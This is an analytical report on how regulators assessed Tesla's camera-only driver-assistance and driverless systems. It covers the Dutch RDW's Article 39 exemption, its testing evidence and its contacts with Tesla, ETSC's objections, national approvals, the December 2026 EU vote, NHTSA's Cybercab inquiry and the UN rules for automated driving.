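All these totals combine different versions of the software. If the Dutch Teslas had driven their 24 million km with three versions in equal shares, the 8 million km for each version would support a bound of only one relevant incident per 2.7 million km. Retraining a network can change its response to any image, including images it handled well before. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly and make earlier evidence unrepresentative.

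Restarting the kilometre count from zero after every update would be impractical and would discourage makers from correcting known faults. A common compromise is to replay recorded drives through the new software and look for objects that the old version found and the new one misses. This can replace a new road test of the perception software if the maker has shown that the replay is accurate and that nothing else has changed. A new camera or mounting height would still require fresh recordings. Replay is less useful for testing planning because it is an open-loop test, in which the recorded scene does not respond to the software's decisions.

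Waymo uses a safety case, not its crash record, to decide before release whether a new version is safe enough. It uses the crash record later to check its methods. This is a sensible use of mileage, but it means the published figures always come from software that the company may have replaced.

### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance that test vehicles must drive. They found shortcomings in all ten, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

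One method shortens the required test distance by counting dangerous behaviour instead of injuries, since most dangerous behaviour does no harm. Suppose an authority accepts one injury from needless braking per 100 million km. Suppose also that another car is close behind in one in ten cases of needless braking, that its driver fails to avoid a collision in one in five of those cases, and that half of those collisions injure someone. Needless braking then leads to injury once in 100 times, so the authority can accept it once per million km. The required event-free distance falls from 300 million km to 3 million. The maker needs evidence for all three fractions, which can vary with the system, for example if it tends to brake in dense traffic.

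Another method is to count events that happen more often than the failures themselves. An emergency-braking system may wrongly predict a collision many times for each time it brakes unnecessarily. If the maker knows what share of false predictions leads to braking, it can estimate the rate of unnecessary braking by counting false predictions. Testers can also fit a curve to near misses and extrapolate from it to collisions. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies in which this extrapolation matched real crash statistics and required much less driving, although the result depended on how the researchers measured a near miss. But if a car's own cameras measure the distances, near misses with pedestrians they never detected will be missing from the data.

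A maker can also test mostly in difficult conditions and correct for this afterwards. If fog makes up 1% of normal driving but 50% of the test, each failure in fog counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. Testing this way provides far more evidence about fog per kilometre driven, but the correction works only if the tester knows how common each condition is in normal driving. Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had applied this method to road tests of this kind.

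Testing selected situations is another substitute for driving long distances. Tesla reports more than 230,000 such tests at junctions, crossings and roundabouts in six European cities, without a safety-critical event. By the same rule as for kilometres, the true rate could still be as high as one event in about 77,000 situations. A car that passes five such situations per kilometre would encounter 77,000 of them in about 15,000 km, roughly a year's driving. The tests also repeat fixed routes, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

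Simulation can repeat dangerous situations without hurting anyone. The tester estimates how often each situation occurs per hour of driving, simulates the car's response many times and adds up the expected collisions. If a child runs out once in 10,000 hours and the simulated car hits the child in 2% of runs, this situation contributes one collision per 500,000 hours. Betschinske and colleagues see two main weaknesses. Models of sensors and surroundings are not yet accurate enough to replace road tests completely, and no agreed measure shows when the list of situations is long enough. Without realistic glare, a simulation cannot test how the car responds to a pedestrian in low sun, however many kilometres it covers. Developers also need cars on real roads to find out which situations to simulate and how often they occur.

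## What approval authorities have accepted and what they still ask for

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system its first approval in the European Union. About a dozen member states now allow it, and all 27 may vote on it on 15 December. RDW has described its procedure but has not published its test results, so outsiders can judge the kinds of evidence it accepted but not how well the system performed.

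### What the Dutch approval covers

The system, which Tesla then called FSD Supervised, steers, brakes and accelerates in towns as well as on motorways. In its April explanation of the approval, RDW stressed that a car with the system "is not self-driving". Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be able to take over immediately. Sensors check where drivers are looking and whether their hands are free. Drivers who keep looking away get warnings and are eventually blocked from switching the system on for a while.

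RDW therefore approved the cameras and the network in combination with a supervising driver, without concluding that they are safe enough on their own. Its main public argument is about the driver. In April it said that "continuous strict monitoring" made the system safer than other driver-assistance systems.

Monitoring helps most with errors that develop slowly, such as drifting towards a parked van. It helps less if the car fails to brake for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead at 50 km/h. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has about 9 metres left to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. In practice, the driver also needs time to realise that the car is not going to brake.

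### Regulation 171 and the exemption

UN Regulation No. 171 sets the requirements for driver control assistance systems, which can steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. A UN forum adopted it in February 2024, and it was due to take effect that September, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that European rules currently allow hands-free systems of this kind only on motorways. Tesla's system goes beyond what these rules allow, and RDW considers some of the regulation's fixed limits and test methods unsuitable for end-to-end models.

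A maker whose technology does not fit the rules can apply for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858. Ford used this route for BlueCruise, its hands-off system for motorways. Under the conditions reproduced in Gouweleeuw and Mostert's slides for RDW, the maker must explain why the technology conflicts with the rules and how it affects safety and the environment. It must also present test results proving "at least an equivalent level of safety" to the requirements it wants to be exempt from. If the maker meets every condition, the authority has to grant the approval.

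Drivers are required to hold the wheel partly so that they stay ready to steer. A manufacturer that wants to replace this rule with a camera watching the driver's eyes would have to show that drivers respond as well with their hands in their laps. If they took 0.4 seconds longer, a car at 50 km/h would travel another 5.6 metres before they acted, and the manufacturer would have to compensate for that another way.

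Article 39 does not require a maker to show that its system prevents crashes. It also leaves open how to measure equivalence, which is difficult when a neural network's output replaces a fixed limit. RDW has not published a list of the requirements it waived or the measure it used for each, so nobody outside the process can check its finding of equivalence.

### From the management audit to monthly reports

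Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe how RDW generally assesses such systems. The authority compares the technology with the existing rules and works out which exemptions the technology needs. It then examines the maker's data, studies and test reports, and verifies them through its own checks.

The safety management audit covers the maker's whole organisation. Auditors can look at, for instance, how the company investigates a near miss or who can stop a software release. A well-run company is more likely to find and correct a weakness in its vision model, but the audit does not measure how often the model fails to detect people.

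RDW also assesses the safety concept, the maker's account of what could go wrong and what would prevent harm. This step is the closest to a safety case. For the pedestrian in low sun, a good safety concept would explain how the car detects the glare, whether it slows down and when it alerts the driver. The concept can still omit a danger that nobody at the company has thought of. RDW reviews it again after the tests.

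Before relying on simulated results, RDW checks the simulation tool. One way is to stage the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator. If the car starts braking 28 metres from a dummy on the track and 27 metres from it in the simulator, the tool is probably good enough for that manoeuvre. The match would not show that the tool reproduces glare or a dirty lens.

Track tests let RDW stage dangerous situations safely, and drives on public roads add situations that nobody planned. The slides also require "proving statistical relevance", presumably so that approval does not rest on a few lucky runs. But neither kind of test is likely to include many of the rare combinations of conditions in which a camera network fails.

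The maker must keep reporting after approval. RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly for the time being, and it can investigate further or impose measures. RDW must also consider whether software updates, which can change how the network behaves, affect the exemptions.

### RDW's tests and Tesla's data

RDW published four figures in June 2026, after the Dutch minister had answered questions about the approval in parliament.

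| Evidence | Who produced it | When |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads | RDW | Before approval |
| More than 1,000 test runs | RDW | Before approval |
| Data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe | Test cars, apparently Tesla's | Before approval |
| About 24 million km without "relevant incidents" | Tesla's Dutch customers | After approval |

Most of the 1.8 million km probably comes from Tesla's test fleet, although RDW mentions the distance in its account of its own testing. RDW can hardly have driven that far itself, since a single car would have had to average 600 km/h to cover the distance in 3,000 hours. RDW also writes elsewhere that it used data from test vehicles with the system and that Tesla supplied data.

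RDW's own test hours and runs are the most independent part of the evidence. They covered busy city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather. But RDW has not published how many runs took place at night or in glare, or how many the car failed. If it spread 1,000 runs evenly over 50 situations, each situation had 20. Even if the car passed all 20 runs in low sun, its true failure rate in those conditions could be as high as about one in seven, at 95% confidence.

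The 1.8 million km are enough to show how smoothly the system drives and how often test drivers take over, but not how often it crashes. Tesla reports one major collision per 3.5 million km in the US when people drive its cars manually with active safety features. At that rate, we would expect an average of about 0.5 major collisions in 1.8 million km, and only about one if the system crashed twice as often.

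Customers drove the 24 million km after the April decision, so those kilometres could not have influenced it. The driving shows that drivers and the system together did not have frequent serious problems, but the distance is too short to compare death rates.

RDW also compared data from the test cars with data from recent Teslas without the system. It checked that Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its own experts reviewed the statistics. These checks guard against invented or missing data, but not against an unfair comparison.

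Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, describes a problem with a study that Tesla sent to European regulators. Tesla's professional drivers supervised the cars with Full Self-Driving, while ordinary owners drove the cars without it. If the professionals brake hard half as often as owners in any car, the cars with the system will show half as much hard braking even if the system has no effect.

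Tesla had not recorded enough distance with the system to compare crashes, so it instead counted horn and indicator use, strong acceleration and braking, automatic emergency braking and hard cornering. Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed the study for Reuters. They considered hard braking a better sign of danger than honking, but said its relation to crash rates was not well established. All seven said the study provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

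Hard braking is also a poor guide to missed pedestrians, because a car does not brake for someone it never notices.

RDW may not have relied on this study. The Norwegian road authority, which has seen the Dutch data, told Reuters that they differ from those Tesla publishes on its website. But RDW also describes a comparison between test cars and ordinary cars, and it has not explained whether or how it corrected for the difference between their drivers.

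Tesla also presented its American safety statistics to the Dutch and Swedish authorities, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). RDW says it did not rely on them and that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, which weakens American crashes and crash statistics as evidence for or against the European version.

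### How closely RDW worked with Tesla

The assessment took more than 18 months. In November 2025, RDW (2025) said that Tesla was expected to show in February 2026 that its system met the required standards. Emails from the period, which Reuters obtained under public-records laws, raise doubts about how firmly RDW resisted pressure.

*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarises emails between Tesla and RDW, the Dutch regulator. In April 2025, Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill for five months of RDW's work and said it would withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW might reduce its work. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to witness the tests, and RDW offered to watch some of them remotely. When Tesla objected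 to a meeting about software updates, an RDW employee replied that RDW did not want to "dive too deep in technical details".

RDW answered that contact with a manufacturer is routine in an assessment and does not compromise its independence. Some closeness is unavoidable because only Tesla can explain how its system works, and RDW calls for close collaboration from an early stage in its slides. Watching a test by video can also be adequate if the inspector chooses the test and receives the raw data. The reply about updates is more worrying, because the approval is only as good as the control over later software versions. The emails do not show what RDW examined afterwards, or that RDW passed the car on a test it had failed.

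### The case for public evidence of a benefit

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based advocacy group, sent RDW nine questions. RDW had stated that correct use of the system "makes a positive contribution to road safety". In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked for public evidence that the system adds to the safety benefit of the emergency braking and lane keeping that EU law already requires in new cars.

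The measured safety benefit of a driver-assistance system can depend on which cars are used for comparison. Suppose cars without any assistance have 100 crashes over some distance, and cars with only the mandatory systems have 70. If cars that also have Tesla's system have 70 crashes over the same distance, they have 30% fewer crashes than unassisted cars, but Tesla's system has added no benefit. ETSC cites research by the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, which found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

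*Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), quotes Jennifer Homendy, head of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. She calls such systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements". ETSC adds that the more capable a system seems, the worse people get at supervising it. It asked RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, how hands-off driving affects reaction times, whether RDW had tested the system at night, and how it had dealt with the American investigation of crashes in poor visibility.

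In a June letter to transport ministers, ETSC wrote that RDW's claim must show both that the system brings an additional benefit and that it does not create new risks. This is a reasonable test of RDW's public statement, but it is stricter than Article 39. A system could be as safe as the waived rules require without saving any lives. RDW could lawfully approve it, but would have no grounds for claiming that it improves road safety.

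RDW told Reuters in August that it could not release documents on its testing because of its "obligation to protect manufacturer-specific information". It said it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and does not withhold information at Tesla's request. But the emails show that in April 2025 Tesla asked for confirmation that RDW would "never" release a particular document, and refused to provide more information until this was clear. Authorities in six other European countries also told Reuters they could not release the data.

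Secrecy is much easier to justify for the network's design or Tesla's source code than for the number of night-time runs and the share that the car passed, from which a competitor would seem to learn little. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why such details could not be public. RDW did not explain to Reuters how its conclusions about performance could reveal trade secrets.

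RDW has already changed one of those conclusions. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June "at least as safe". The later wording is closer to the legal test of equivalence, but RDW has published no data to support either claim.

### What other countries decided

Other member states may recognise the Dutch approval before the EU votes, but do not have to. The Czech Ministry of Transport said it would not repeat RDW's tests but would check whether the approved function suited Czech law and traffic. Most of the technical evidence behind a dozen national approvals comes from the same Dutch file, so they do not amount to a dozen independent safety assessments.

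ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* reports that Lithuania and Estonia were among the first to follow. Belgium, Denmark and the Czech Republic had joined them by October. The Finnish agency Traficom (2026) was still examining the approval in June. It told Reuters that the system often made safer decisions than a human driver, but the agency had concerns about steep, winding roads and about whether drivers could take over safely after a sudden mistake. Finland approved the system in November, according to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving cars ahead of EU vote* (2026). Italy is the most populous country to have begun a rollout.

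The larger countries asked for changes. France said in July that it would not accept the system in its current form because of speeding and weak driver monitoring, and announced in September that it would run its own tests. Germany's transport ministry discussed technical details and liability with Tesla. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed on a limit for speeding and that the ministry considered the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading.

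Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Drivers can now set it to exceed the speed limit by up to 10%, down from 50%. Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, adds that this allowance resets to zero each time the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and that inattention warnings come earlier.

Lower speed gives the cameras and the network more time, although none of these changes improves either. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the old setting allowed 75 km/h and the new one allows 55 km/h. Suppose the car detects a pedestrian at 30 metres, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 75 km/h, it hits the pedestrian at about 45 km/h. At 55 km/h, it stops with almost six metres to spare.

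The margin is only useful if the car reads the speed limit correctly. A Belgian safety group found in September that the system often misreads speed limits, as Claims Journal also reported. A car that reads a 30 km/h sign as 50 could drive at 55 km/h even with the new restriction.

### The vote on 15 December

The Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles, which represents the member states, decides for the whole EU. It discussed the system on 5 May without voting, according to electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026). Emails described in Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) had already revealed doubts among several authorities. A second discussion was scheduled for 30 June, and the vote that many expected in October was delayed to December. In late November, the European Commission moved the meeting from 1 to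 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so if both had opposed the system, almost every other country would have had to support it.

France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced on 4 December that his country would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) says the ministry also asked for closer monitoring of the system in France and a prompt response to drivers' feedback. Germany was already supportive, so approval now looks likely but not certain. Jakobi reported on 2 December that, according to a Commission letter, everyone involved still considered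 technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, but the full list is not public.

If the committee approves the system, Tesla can offer it throughout the EU. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals expire after six months. Approval would also affect other makers, because, as ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out, Article 40 would then require the Commission to propose matching amendments to Regulation 171. Hands-off driving in towns could become part of the ordinary rules after a decision in a closed committee, where outside groups such as ETSC have no formal right to be heard.

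### The Cybercab and American self-certification

Under American self-certification, Tesla did not need federal approval of its driverless Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, before using it in a commercial service. After certifying that the cars met all applicable federal safety standards, Tesla began operating a small number of them in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day.

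Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, and that it wants to know how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to the car. A maker might argue, for instance, that a rule about the driver's mirrors is meaningless in a car without a driver.

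NHTSA began asking for the Cybercabs' certification data on the day they started carrying the public in Austin. The inquiry concerns compliance, and even a favourable result would not establish that the cameras detect pedestrians reliably. A car can meet every applicable equipment standard and still have a poor vision model. By contrast, RDW in the Netherlands spent more than 18 months assessing a system that a human must supervise.

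The American system relies more on finding problems once cars are on the road, which requires good crash information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025 with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla had the crash description, software version and operating area blacked out in the public reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars braked for something that was not there.

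The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) notes that the EU has no body for road crashes equivalent to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate crashes and publish its findings. If a camera-equipped car hits a pedestrian in the EU, there may be no public account of what its cameras detected.

### UN rules for driverless cars

The UN rules of June 2026 cover cars that drive without supervision, so they do not apply to Tesla's Dutch approval. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the UN forum adopted identical requirements in two votes, for two international agreements with different members. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. François Guichard, the secretary of the responsible working party, expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, so Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December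 2026.

The other text, a global technical regulation, needs further steps by each country. China is preparing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 that add more detailed technical requirements and rules on training users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The United States also supported the text, but its support does not in itself replace self-certification with approval before sale.

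According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the rules require audited safety management, monitoring after sale, a safety case showing that the car can perform the entire driving task, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that the car must also store data about its automated driving.

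These steps resemble RDW's, but they have to support a stronger claim. RDW could count on a driver to correct some errors, whereas the maker of a driverless car must explain in its safety case what happens when nobody corrects them. Sidley notes that the rules set no single performance threshold. Two authorities could therefore accept different miss rates for pedestrians, or a safety case with no miss rate. GlobalAutoRegs's summary does not list a second type of sensor among the requirements, so a camera-only maker can apply if it can make its case.

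The FIA, a motoring federation, supports the UN rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology". The first applications for approval will show how much evidence authorities demand for the vision model itself.

The table sets out what authorities have asked for so far, for driver assistance and driverless cars.

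| Kind of evidence | Who has required it | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the maker's safety management | RDW; UN driverless rules | How often the vision model misses people |
| Safety concept or safety case | RDW; UN driverless rules | Safety in situations the maker did not foresee |
| Simulation | RDW, after checking the tool; UN driverless rules | Behaviour in conditions the tool does not reproduce, such as glare |
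| Track tests | RDW; UN driverless rules | Reliability in rare combinations of conditions |
| Tests on public roads | RDW; UN driverless rules | The rate of serious crashes |
| Proof of safety equivalent to the waived rules | RDW, under Article 39 | Any benefit beyond mandatory braking and lane keeping |
| Lower speed margin and stricter driver monitoring | France, Germany and other EU states | Whether the cameras detect what they need to |
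| Reports after sale | RDW, monthly; UN driverless rules | For driver assistance, how safe the system would be without its driver |
| Data behind the maker's own certification | NHTSA, for the Cybercab | How well the car perceives the road |
| Detection distances and warning delays in poor visibility | NHTSA, for Tesla's driver assistance | Performance in conditions nobody has measured |
| Public proof of an added safety benefit | No authority; ETSC has asked for it | Whether the benefit would last as drivers grow used to the system |
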